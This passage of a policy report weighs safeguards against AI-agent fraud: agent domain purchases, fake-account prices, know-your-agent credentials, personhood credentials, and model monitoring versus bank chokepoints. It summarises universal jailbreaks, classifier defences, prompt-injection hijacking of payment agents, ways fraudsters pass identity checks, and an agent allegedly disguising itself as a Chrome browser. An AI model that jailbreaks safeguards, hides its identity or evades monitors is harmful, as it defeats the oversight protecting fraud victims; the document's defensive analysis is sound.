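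The supply of malicious domains still looks large. Interisle (2026), a consulting firm that studies cybercrime, told ICANN's board that security companies had already blocklisted 10% of all generic domains registered in 2025. The figure shows that buying a new domain remained easy after the contract changes, but not whether the changes failed, because there might have been even more malicious domains without them.

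### When an agent buys the domain

Software has been able to register domains for years, but a person usually had to open the account and enter a card number first. On April 30, 2026, Cloudflare, which sells domains and hosts websites, launched a service with Stripe that lets agents do most of this work. Cloudflare says an agent can open an account, start a paid subscription, register a domain and get the credentials to put a site online. A person only has to accept the terms of service, according to Neowin's *AI agents can now provision Cloudflare on behalf of their users*.

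PPC Land's *Cloudflare lets AI agents open accounts, buy domains and ship code* (2026) reports that the service is part of Stripe Projects, which was still in open beta when the service launched. Stripe lists more than 60 providers, including suppliers of hosting, databases and AI models. An agent working for the shoe shop could therefore get most of the technical services it needs through one Stripe account.

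Stripe pays each provider with a payment token and by default limits the agent's spending to $100 a month per provider, according to Cloudflare's announcement as quoted by sysdesign-wiki. The user can change this limit or set one for all providers combined, according to Stripe's *projects billing* documentation. Stripe presents the per-provider limits as protection against an agent spending the whole budget in one place.

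The cap works well at limiting an honest user's accidental losses. If their agent starts buying domains by mistake, they will lose at most $100 at Cloudflare that month. They could lose more across several providers, because 60 separate limits of $100 add up to $6,000 unless the user also sets an overall limit.

As a control on misuse, the cap is much weaker:

- **It doesn't restrict what the agent buys or why.** At $10 a domain, $100 would pay for ten domains a month, and the shoe shop needs only one at a time.
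- **The operator controls it.** When the limit blocks a purchase, Stripe's support page tells the user how to raise it.
- **It applies to one customer's spending.** Someone with several Stripe accounts would have several limits.

The cap might slow a large network that uses many accounts to avoid attention. Replacing BogusBazaar's 22,500 active domains at $10 each would cost $225,000, which is 2,250 times the monthly limit. But a network that size could buy its domains from a cheaper registrar with no limit.

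INFERMAL's finding about software access is a reason to watch this service, though it doesn't show that Cloudflare will attract more criminals. The phishing domains in the study predate the service by more than two years, and most registrars with software access don't require a Stripe login. That login could make takedowns more effective. If Cloudflare supplies both the domain and the hosting, it can remove them together, and Stripe can see what else the account has bought. A fraudster who loses the Stripe account would have to replace several services at once, unless they already had another account in someone else's name.

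## Can identity checks tie an agent to an accountable person?

Criminals can buy accounts in other people's names. The price is part of what they spend to start again after a ban, and a rough measure of how hard a company's identity check is to pass.

### What does a false account cost?

Most of the price evidence concerns phone verification, where a website texts a code to a phone number before it opens an account. Researchers bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts from criminal sellers for a ten-month study, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014). Google also gave them a random sample of 300,000 phone-verified accounts that it had disabled for abuse.

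Phone-verified Google accounts cost $85 to $500 per thousand, according to *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a presentation by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues. A thousand Yahoo accounts cost $8, so the phone check made false accounts at least ten times as expensive. Google disabled 68% of the first batch within a month. At $150 per thousand, each account that lasts a month therefore costs about 47 cents instead of 15 cents.

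After Google's campaign against cheap phone numbers, account prices rose only to their earlier level. They had dropped by 30 to 40% while sellers were using free internet phone numbers, which Google then blocked or restricted. When the researchers bought more accounts that April, one internet phone company's share had fallen from 80% to 12%, but the sellers had found other numbers.

Google could not simply block the phone companies that criminals used most. Ten companies supplied the numbers for half of the abusive accounts, but for most of the largest ones, more than 90% of registrations were legitimate.

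The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) has tracked prices in this market since 2024. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the index collects prices from a few large sellers and gives more weight to those with more stock. It covers more than 500 platforms, including Amazon's cloud service, OpenAI, online banks and crypto exchanges. Criminals can therefore pay to get past the phone check at several companies whose services an agent might need, though a bank will usually ask for more than a phone number.

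University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for a single verification in the year to July 2025:

| Country of the phone number | Price | Platform, averaged worldwide | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X | $0.10 |
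| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. But a country's rules protect a platform only if the number's country matters there. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where other users can see a number's country. Prices on Facebook and Instagram showed no link to elections. An account registered on either with a cheap Russian number can post about an American election, and few readers will notice.

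The French agency could have verified its roughly 320 fake accounts for about $32 at 10 cents each. Even at the Japanese price, it would have paid about $1,600, which a firm with paying clients could afford.

The listed price can understate the real cost. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. If both charged 26 cents an attempt, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first and 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, because platforms now recognise many virtual ones.

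Governments have also started to target the supply. In April 2025, Britain passed a law against SIM farms, which use thousands of SIM cards to pass these checks. After Russia banned registering accounts for other people, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers, though some still sell foreign numbers from Russia. In October 2025, police seized 40,000 active SIM cards from a network behind almost 50 million fake accounts, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims*. A lasting rise in verification prices would be better evidence of success than the number of cards seized.

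### Can forged documents and faces pass?

Banks and crypto exchanges often ask for an identity document and a photo or video of the customer's face. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, warned that since 2023 banks had been reporting more suspected AI-generated media in fraud, often as false identity documents. Criminals had used such documents to open accounts, which they then used to receive and launder money from other frauds. Banks often discovered the forgeries only when they rechecked the documents, sometimes because of suspicious activity on the account.

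Later evidence adds cases but few numbers. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, which draws on a June 2025 meeting of the anti-money-laundering body, describes criminals who combined victims' and suspects' details into new identities and used them to open bank accounts. In another country, securities fraudsters used faked media to pass the checks on their crypto wallets. These cases show that forgeries can pass identity checks, but we can't tell how often they do without knowing how many attempts failed.

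A US government test in 2025 measured the error rates of seven systems that check identity documents. The testers used real documents from Maryland and California and forgeries from a Homeland Security laboratory. Only two systems met the minimum standard for rejecting forgeries, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

The weaker of those two accepted just under 5.7% of the forgeries. Another system rejected far fewer genuine documents, only 0.6%, but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. Systems that compare a customer's face with the photo on a document did better, with 10 of 16 meeting the minimum standard. The forgeries weren't necessarily made with AI, so the test doesn't measure how much AI has weakened the checks.

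### From a person to an agent

Even a perfect customer check shows a company only who opened the account. It doesn't show a seller which agent is placing an order or whether the account holder allowed the agent to place it. Know-your-agent schemes are meant to supply this information.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call the basic step identity binding. Someone verifies the identity of a person or company, then links it to an agent or its actions, much as a registry links a licence plate to a driver. The link may need to point to one running copy of the agent, because different people's copies of the same agent can behave differently. A trusted company could keep the identity private and release it only when the law requires.

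The most detailed recent design comes from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a worldwide system of identification codes for companies. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that moves a company's money between currencies:

1. **The company proves who it is.** It has an identification code and a digital credential that anyone can check.
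2. **An officer proves their role.** The chief financial officer has a credential linked to the company's.
3. **The officer grants authority.** They sign an Agent Mandate Credential, which sets out what the agent may do, how much it may spend, whom it may pay and when the permission expires.
4. **The payment company checks the chain.** The agent sends all the credentials with its payment instruction. The payment company verifies them, confirms that the mandate is still valid and compares the payment with the limits.
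5. **The officer can revoke the mandate.** The agent then loses its authority, while the company keeps its bank account and its other agents.

Revocation takes effect only when other companies learn of it. Checking the whole chain for every payment is expensive, so a payment company may store and reuse the result for a while. If an agent makes ten $50 payments a minute and the payment company refreshes its records once an hour, the agent could spend up to $30,000 after the officer has cancelled its mandate. GLEIF does not specify how recent the information should be or who pays if it is out of date.

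A consumer may not want every shop to learn their name. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more private design from a workshop of researchers, AI companies and regulators. The agent's owner registers with a third party and receives an identifier that doesn't reveal who they are. A shop can ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask the third party for details such as the agent's permissions and the model it uses. If the agent causes harm, a legal process can reveal the owner.

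Websites can already do a simpler check, which confirms that a request comes from the company it claims to come from. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement*, explains that a scheme called Web Bot Auth does this with signatures like those in Visa's scheme, which a website can check against a public registry. This stops a fraudster's bot from posing as OpenAI's, but it identifies the company and not the user.

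Srinivasan goes too far in arguing that the latest version of the x402 payment protocol fills this gap because a wallet's signature identifies the user who authorised the agent. The signature shows only that someone controls the wallet, and anyone can create a wallet for free. A wallet with 10,000 successful transactions may still deserve more trust than a new one, since its owner has a reputation to lose.

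### What is already in use?

| Scheme | What it identifies | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed web requests | The company behind an agent | In use by OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard |
| Visa's and Mastercard's agent schemes | A registered agent and a cardholder's permission | Processing purchases since December 2025 |
| Visa, BILL and Billtrust | An agent that pays approved invoices | Live pilot |
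| Kinexys and Hyundai Card | A company's agent and its signed mandate | First phase of a proof of concept completed |
| Ant International, Mastercard and Visa | Trusted agents across different payment networks | Joint work began in September |
| GLEIF's mandate credential | A company, its officer and its agent | Proposal |
| Hadfield and colleagues' registry | An agent with a traceable but undisclosed owner | Proposal |

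The pilots mostly involve companies that already know each other. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reports that in the invoice pilot, Billtrust recognises the agent through Visa's protocol, and the agent then has BILL complete the payment. In the other pilot, an agent for the South Korean card company Hyundai Card managed euros in an account at Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. When this agent asked to exchange currency, a Kinexys agent compared the request with the mandate and could approve it, refuse it or send it to a person. Success would show that honest agents can use such a system, but not that the system keeps out criminals.

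Payment companies have a commercial reason to adopt these schemes anyway. An executive at the payment company FinteqHub told Daly that ordinary fraud software flags a 3 a.m. purchase from a cloud server as suspicious, though it is normal for an agent. A valid credential could keep an honest customer's purchase from being declined.

A credential is more useful if many companies accept it. Gordon (2026), in *‘Know your agent’*, reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa are planning a framework to let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise the same agents. The three companies are working through an industry group convened by Singapore's central bank.

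GLEIF's mandate credential is much further from use. Nobody has defined its exact format or a standard way for payment companies to check it. It is also unclear whether an agent could pass on its authority when it hands part of a job to another agent. That matters because agents increasingly work in groups, and some exist only for the duration of a small task.

### A stolen or bought identity

If the invented shoe shop's operator pays a money mule to pass the identity check, the rest of the chain will work as designed. The mule's identity is real, the mandate has a valid signature, and the agent stays within its limits. An investigator who follows the chain will find the mule rather than the operator.

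A company credential adds an obstacle, but not necessarily a large one, because a fraudster can register a company or use someone else's. The credential confirms that the company exists and that a particular officer authorised the agent, but not that the company has the goods it offers for sale.

The chain becomes more useful once someone discovers the fraud. If every agent under the false identity depends on the same credential, revoking it could stop them all at once, provided the companies they deal with check whether it has been revoked.

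The operator's cost per agent depends on how many agents one identity can support. A false identity that costs $300 adds $3 per agent if it can support 100 agents, but $300 if a new customer may register only one. A registry could start new customers with a low limit and raise it as they build a record, much as banks hold back money from risky new sellers. Large companies with good reasons to run thousands of agents would need an exception, which would give criminals a reason to take over their accounts.

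### A hijacked agent with valid credentials

A hijacked agent has a correct identity and an honest owner. In Abbasova's example of the invoice with hidden text, the payment is within the agent's £1,000 limit, so a check of its identity and spending limit would find nothing wrong.

A more specific mandate might prevent the loss. GLEIF's design allows a mandate to list the parties an agent may pay. If the list includes each supplier's bank account, the payment company will reject a payment to the criminal's account even though the agent requested it. If the list contains only names, the criminal may be able to keep the supplier's name and change the account number.

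Another approach is to keep the credentials away from the model. Terminal 3, a security company that contributed to the GLEIF paper, has a system in which the model can plan a payment, but separate, protected software holds the keys and applies the rules. Someone who hijacks the model can't simply copy the keys. They can still request any payment the rules allow, so the system limits the damage from a hijacking but doesn't detect it.

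Detecting the theft would require proof that the agent is still running the software and instructions its owner approved, which GLEIF lists as an open problem. Even a perfect software check might miss the criminal Abbasova describes, who changes only what the agent reads. The credential still helps after the theft, because it leads quickly to an owner who can revoke it and has strong reason to.

### An agent that never declares itself

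A dishonest operator can avoid the whole chain by never presenting a credential, because an agent that controls an ordinary browser can look much like a person. According to Srinivasan, Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity alleges that the company's Comet browser identified itself as ordinary Chrome when its agent was shopping.

The registry that Hadfield and colleagues describe makes checking optional, which should help it spread. Honest owners may sign up because a credential gets their agents past fraud filters. Criminals gain much less from signing up, and they lose nothing by staying out if shops keep serving agents without credentials.

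Refusing undeclared agents becomes more reasonable as more honest ones declare themselves. Imagine that a shop's website receives 10,000 visits from agents, of which 100 are malicious and undeclared. If only 10% of the honest visits come from agents that declare themselves with credentials, refusing the rest would turn away 8,910 honest visits, or about 89 for each malicious one. If 99% do, it would turn away 99 honest visits, or about one for each malicious one.

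But this assumes that the shop can recognise an undeclared agent. If it can't, the 100 malicious visits are mixed in with those of its human customers. With 90,000 human visits, about one undeclared visit in 900 would be malicious, and few shops would turn away every undeclared visitor to block the malicious ones.

A refusal might have some legal force. As Srinivasan explains, liability under US computer-fraud law depends on whether someone got around a technical barrier, and websites' instructions to bots have so far been only requests. A site that demanded a signed credential would have a stronger claim against anyone who forged one or bypassed the check. This could influence a company such as Perplexity, which can be sued, but is unlikely to deter an anonymous fraudster.

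Refusal is most practical where everyone already has to prove who they are. An agent gains little by posing as a person at a bank, because a person also needs an identity document to open an account. Hadfield and colleagues suggest asking agents for more information before they open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. Security in these places again depends on the document check, where most of the tested systems did badly.

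The shoe shop needs a bank account, so it would face such a check. Its customers could impose another. If people send agents to shop for them, those agents could refuse to pay any shop that can't show a credential from a verified company. The operator would then have to obtain a company identity and risk losing it when customers complained. Small honest shops would need one too, and the rule would work only if most shopping agents followed it.

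### Proving that you are a person

Social networks and discussion sites let people join without showing a passport, and many users have good reasons to stay anonymous. Personhood credentials are a proposed way to limit fake accounts while preserving anonymity. An issuer, such as a government, confirms that someone is a real person and gives them one credential. They can prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing their name.

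To protect privacy, the design gives each person a different pseudonym on each website, so two sites can't compare records to find out that they share a user. It also prevents the issuer from seeing where people use their credentials. The pseudonym stays the same within each site, so the site can stop someone from opening 50 accounts and keep a banned user from coming back.

This would raise the cost of fake accounts far more than a phone check does. An operator who wanted 250 accounts on one site would need credentials from 250 people, whereas one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. If renting a credential cost $20, the accounts would cost $5,000 instead of about $25. The $20 is a guess, because there is no established market for these credentials. Money mules already let criminals use their bank accounts, so some people would probably rent out a credential too, especially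 if they expected no consequences.

A personhood credential is weaker for holding anyone responsible, because its privacy protections also prevent tracing. If an agent uses one to harass someone, the website can ban the pseudonym, but neither the site nor the issuer can tell the police whose it is. The registry that Hadfield and colleagues propose could identify the owner after a legal process. But a thief could steal its list of who owns which agent, or a government could misuse it.

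The credential also does not show that a person is at the keyboard, because its owner can pass the check and then let an agent write everything. That may be acceptable if the aim is to limit each person to one account. Chan and colleagues mention a similar use, in which an agent reveals only that a real person is responsible for it. The credential is less helpful to a dating site that wants to promise its users a human conversation.

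The limit of one credential per person also depends on the issuers. If a website accepts ten issuers that don't compare their records, one person might be able to open ten accounts. A single issuer would prevent this, but could also shut people out of much of the internet by refusing them a credential or losing their records. A site could reduce this risk by giving people without credentials limited access, such as letting them read but not post.

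## Do chokepoints work better than monitoring what agents say and do?

A company can use an identity check to learn who opened an account, but not what that customer's agent is doing. The company that hosts the agent's model has a better chance of finding out, because it can monitor the prompts and replies. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block those that look dangerous. They also search their records afterwards, which is how Anthropic found the criminal who stole data from 17 organisations.

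The table compares monitoring with refusal by a bank or payment company, the most promising chokepoint for misuse that makes money. The entries are judgements.

| | Monitoring by the model's host | Refusal by a bank or payment company |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any misuse that uses a hosted model | Misuse that has to collect money |
| Timing | Can act before any harm | Before a fake shop opens, but after a data theft |
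| False alarms | Very common, but often cheap | Less common, but expensive for the customer |
| Adaptation | Criminals can copy a working bypass, but the host can block it for everyone | Each operator needs a separate account |
| Privacy | Exposes private conversations | Exposes identity documents and payments |

### Where monitoring does better

By the time an exchange could have refused to convert the data thief's ransom, the thief already had the files. The agent's earlier steps all went through a model that Anthropic could monitor.

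Monitoring also covers misuse that involves no payment from the victim, such as espionage, sabotage and harassment. No bank would have noticed the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected and linked to the Chinese state. Monitoring can let a company act before harm is done, but Anthropic detected this campaign after the group had already broken into some of its targets.

Monitoring is also less vulnerable to false identities. The activist who used stolen API keys passed every account check, but a request to break into a server looks the same whoever pays for it. When a criminal hijacks an agent, the text it processes contains the criminal's instructions, which monitoring could detect.

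Gardhouse and colleagues note that model providers can also decide when to release a new capability and who can use it. Improving one safeguard on a hosted model can protect everyone who might be harmed by its misuse, while a bank's new check covers only that bank's customers.

### How hard are the safeguards to get round?

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

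Jailbreaks were becoming harder to find for requests about biological weapons. The Institute's experts needed 10 minutes to get past one leading system's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. With a system released six months later, they needed over seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak. Safeguards were usually weaker outside biology. They were also weak for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its tendency to refuse and switch off the classifiers around it.

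Anthropic has since published a stronger defence. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that works in three steps:

1. **A cheap check covers every exchange.** It uses numbers that the model has already calculated while writing its reply, so it adds almost no cost.
2. **A second classifier examines suspicious exchanges.** It considers the reply together with the request, because attackers had fooled an older system with replies that looked harmless on their own.
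3. **The system combines the two results.** If the combined score is too high, it refuses.

Testers attacked this system for more than 1,700 hours, and nobody found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. That is encouraging. However, an earlier version also survived the official testing programme, but experts outside the programme still broke it with considerable effort and automated tools.

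Other results from 2026 show how much protection varies between models:

- Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts working with the UK Institute found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious query that OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent.
- OpenAI's next generation did better in the company's own tests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
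- The research group FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak below $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300, and Grok's weakest area cost $24.
- FAR.AI also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skilled attackers succeeded 98 to 100% of the time, and a public jailbreak for the previous model still worked without any changes.

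An attacker can also keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95% chance against Gemini. If the provider closed each account after ten failures, the attacker would need up to five accounts for those 50 attempts, so the safeguard would be stronger if accounts were expensive to replace.

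The price of a jailbreak is similar to a switching cost, except that many criminals can split it. If 100 of them share a $14,000 jailbreak, each pays $140, whereas sharing one merchant account would raise suspicion. But the provider can stop all 100 at once by fixing the weakness the jailbreak exploits.

Anthropic fixed Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities that the safeguards were supposed to keep it from finding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that within about two weeks the company had trained a classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time. The fix also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so a criminal who wanted them didn't need Fable 5. The company thinks it is probably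 impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

Jailbreaks can make the model worse at its task. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that disguised the request and the reply. On difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Such a loss of accuracy could ruin a complex attack, though a fake shop can still work with more mistakes.

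The shoe shop's operator may not need a jailbreak. Almost all these tests concern weapons or hacking, not requests for a polite reply about a late parcel. Anthropic lists fraud, scams and automated purchasing as outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers, though separate classifiers cover some topics on that list. We therefore can't use the results for weapons to estimate how well monitoring stops ordinary fraud.

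Even imperfect safeguards can give defenders time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the delay between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its wide availability to criminals an "adaptation buffer". In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The delay has probably already disappeared for fake shops, because they don't need the best models.

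### Why most alarms are wrong

Like software that detects money laundering, even a very accurate monitor will flag mostly harmless activity, because harmful sessions are rare. The table uses invented inputs to compare a model company's monitor with a bank's check on new customers.

| | Monitoring sessions | Checking account applications |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful or malicious | 1,000 | 1,000 |
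| Detection rate | 99% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Correct flags | 990 | 800 |
| False flags | 99,999 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 1% | About 7% |

The monitor is better than the bank's check at telling harmful cases from harmless ones, but only about one in 100 of its roughly 101,000 flags is correct, compared with about one in 14 of the bank's. The bank's flags are more often correct because malicious applications (one in 1,000) are more common than harmful sessions (one in 100,000).

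The bank's advantage depends on these assumptions. Suppose the million applicants become the model company's customers and each runs 100 sessions. If the 1,000 malicious customers misuse every session, there are 100,000 harmful sessions, and about half of the monitor's flags are correct. Monitoring works better against an operator who runs a scam all day than against someone who asks one dangerous question among many ordinary ones. Monitoring can also improve if the company judges each account on all its sessions together.

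Real classifiers can have lower false-alarm rates than the example. Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for the older version. At the new rate, 100 million sessions would still produce 50,000 flags. If 1,000 sessions were harmful, at least 98% of those flags would be wrong.

Developers sometimes choose to accept more false alarms. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wide "safety margin", so its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

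A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only refusals. Artificial Analysis (*Toward a safer future*, 2026) therefore launched an index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. Suppose an employee reviews each flagged session for five minutes, which costs $3, and a wrongly refused bank account costs the applicant $300 in time and lost business. The monitor's false alarms would cost about $300,000 in total, or $300 for each harmful session it finds. The bank's flags are more accurate, but its false alarms would cost about $3 million, or $3,700 for each malicious applicant.

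But a review alone doesn't stop anyone. If the model company suspended every flagged customer and each suspension cost an honest user $50, the false alarms would cost about $5 million. Blocking only the suspicious reply would disrupt honest users less. For example, when Fable 5's new classifier blocked a request, Anthropic passed it to a less capable model.

A correct refusal by a bank may also achieve more than a correct block by a classifier. A user whose chat is blocked can try different wording a minute later, while a fraudster who loses a merchant account may wait days for another. A model company would probably do best to block individual replies on weak evidence and close accounts only on strong evidence. A bank has fewer mild options when someone applies for an account, though it can offer a low limit or hold back some of the money.

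### How harmless steps add up

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a longer version of their phishing example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. An attacker searches social media profiles for employees who have revealed personal details, writes them persuasive messages, and uses the passwords they give away. The attacker's own software connects these steps, so the model may handle only one of them.

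Using a stolen password to enter someone's account is suspicious by itself, so they go too far in saying that none of these tasks is inherently malicious. But they are right about the first three, and a monitor that detects only the last one has missed most of the attack.

The shoe shop is harder to spot because all its steps can look legitimate. Suppose one shop in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a provider looks for five signs: very low prices, a new domain, many complaints about late parcels, no messages to a supplier, and income that leaves the account immediately. Each sign is three times as common among fraudulent shops as among honest ones. A shop with one sign has about a 0.3% chance of being fraudulent, and a shop with all five has about a 20% chance if the signs are independent.

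An operator who divides the work among five providers might show each only one sign. A provider that sees all five signs should still investigate before closing the account, because four in five such shops would be honest. The real share of honest shops could be even higher, since an honest shop with an unreliable supplier might show several of the signs at once.

Model companies are trying to connect more of the steps in a misuse attempt. OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra are better at using information from several conversations, and it monitors higher-risk users more broadly. The tests that regulators require are less suited to this problem. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that external evaluations of models happen at set intervals, while misuse can develop gradually.

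Connecting the steps reduces privacy because the company has to keep the conversations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic keeps data from these models for 30 days, and sometimes longer, partly to detect abuse spread over many requests. Those records may contain medical questions, legal advice or a business's private code. Forrester also warns that there is now little separation between safety monitoring and possible government access.

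Bank records are sensitive too, but a payment to a hosting company reveals less than a full transcript of what an agent did with the server. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related argument that a model could judge users' intentions better with extensive access to their personal information, but that this access would give thieves more to steal.

### Combining the two

A company doesn't have to choose between monitoring and chokepoints, and an operator who gets past one may fail at the other. Imagine that 1,000 fake shops try to open. Model companies stop 60% of them, which leaves 400. Banks, when tested on their own, stop half of all fake shops. If the two controls fail independently, the banks also stop half of the remaining 400, and the combined result is:

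**1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8, or 80%**

The real result could easily be lower. The 400 operators who got past the model companies probably include the most skilled ones, who may also have better false documents. If the banks stop only 10% of those 400, the two controls together stop 64% of all the operators. A stolen identity could defeat both controls if the model company and the bank rely on the same check.

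Controls can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues found that their low-compute check and their classifier detected partly different signs of harm, so combining them worked better than using either alone. A bank and a model company have even less information in common. If an agent sells shoes that never arrive, its helpful messages to customers may reassure anyone who reads them, but the bank will still see a run of disputed payments.

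Combining two weak signals can produce a much stronger one. Of the 101,000 sessions that the monitor flagged in the earlier example, 990 were harmful. Suppose a payment company then checks the customers behind those sessions, with the same 80% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate as the bank. If its errors are independent of the monitor's, it will flag 792 of the harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones. The share of flagged sessions that are harmful rises from 1% to 44%, but the payment company misses about 200 harmful sessions that the monitor caught. Acting only when both companies are suspicious is therefore a good rule for closing accounts, but it would be a poor one for preventing a catastrophe, when a company may prefer to act on either signal.

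### Where should the main defence be?

People who favour controlling the model itself emphasise that some outputs are harmful in almost any setting. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the view that developers can prevent such outputs most efficiently while building the model. The argument is strongest for weapons, because few honest users need the dangerous details. The UK Institute notes that categories with fewer harmless uses may be easier to protect.

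The writer Derek Thompson suggests that AI's unpredictable dangers justify government limits on what companies can sell. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that keeping powerful models away from criminals relies on "a single chokepoint", and that open-weight models are only months behind. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat the policy.

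They still prefer defences outside the model, such as email filters and staff training. These defences work whether a person, a hosted model or a model on a home computer wrote the message. They also avoid restricting honest users, including security staff who use AI to find and fix weaknesses before criminals exploit them.

This position is compatible with using chokepoints. Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to treating the model as the chokepoint. For biological weapons, they want suppliers to screen orders for dangerous materials, and a supplier that refuses an order is a chokepoint if the buyer has few alternatives. For the shoe shop, a bank that looks for fraud is one of the downstream defences they favour.

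Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is less convincing for break-ins. Downstream defence requires every hospital, school and small public agency to protect itself, and they accept that many are poorly protected and that the US government has been slow to help. A model company that blocks an attack can protect all of these organisations while they improve their security. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run.

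How brittle safeguards are also depends partly on how much effort developers put into them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the brittleness inherent, but jailbreaking some leading models now costs more than a hundred times as much as jailbreaking others. This suggests that developers can do a lot to stop models from complying with clearly dangerous requests, but not with harmful requests that look ordinary.

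Supporters of shared agent infrastructure want to supply the missing context. Chan and colleagues propose that agents carry reliable information about their owners and authority, which would let companies rely less on guessing intentions from text. Recent practice by model companies supports this. Anthropic says much professional security testing differs from an attack mainly in who does it and with what authorisation. It therefore blocked many such requests for Fable 5 until it could better limit access to trustworthy users. OpenAI gives selected testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities and has the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky.

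On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Content classifiers could not identify foreign nationals, because they and Americans can type the same questions.

The best place to start depends on the type of misuse. These are again judgements, and they assume the operator uses a hosted model.

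| Misuse | Most promising control | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fake shop that takes cards | Banks and payment companies | The text looks ordinary, but the shop has to collect money |
| Romance fraud | Dating platforms and payment companies, with help from the model's host | Signs of fraud build up across accounts and conversations |
| Fake remote employment | Employers' identity checks | The work itself can be genuine |
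| Data theft and extortion | Monitoring, then freezes on the ransom | The theft comes before the payment |
| Espionage and sabotage | Monitoring and the victims' own security | The operator doesn't collect money from the victim |
| Influence operations | Social networks' limits on accounts | Political text is usually lawful, but the operation needs many accounts |
| Help with weapons | Model safeguards and screening by suppliers of materials | The information is dangerous, and so are the materials |

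Running an open-weight model at home would remove the monitoring. That would change little for the fake shop, which would still face the strongest control, but it would leave the victim's security as the main obstacle for a spy.

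## What do chokepoints cost lawful users?

A bank that refuses fake shops will also refuse some honest ones, because their applications can look alike. The mistake can be very expensive for an honest owner, because a good chokepoint is by definition slow or costly to replace. An honest shopkeeper may have only one account and need it to pay the rent, while a fraudster can prepare for a closure by keeping spare accounts in other people's names.

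### The blockade of WikiLeaks

In late 2010 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, began releasing about 250,000 US diplomatic cables. In early December Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Western Union and Bank of America stopped handling donations to it, though no court had ordered them to. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Beat the Financial Blockade* says they acted "in response to unofficial government pressure".

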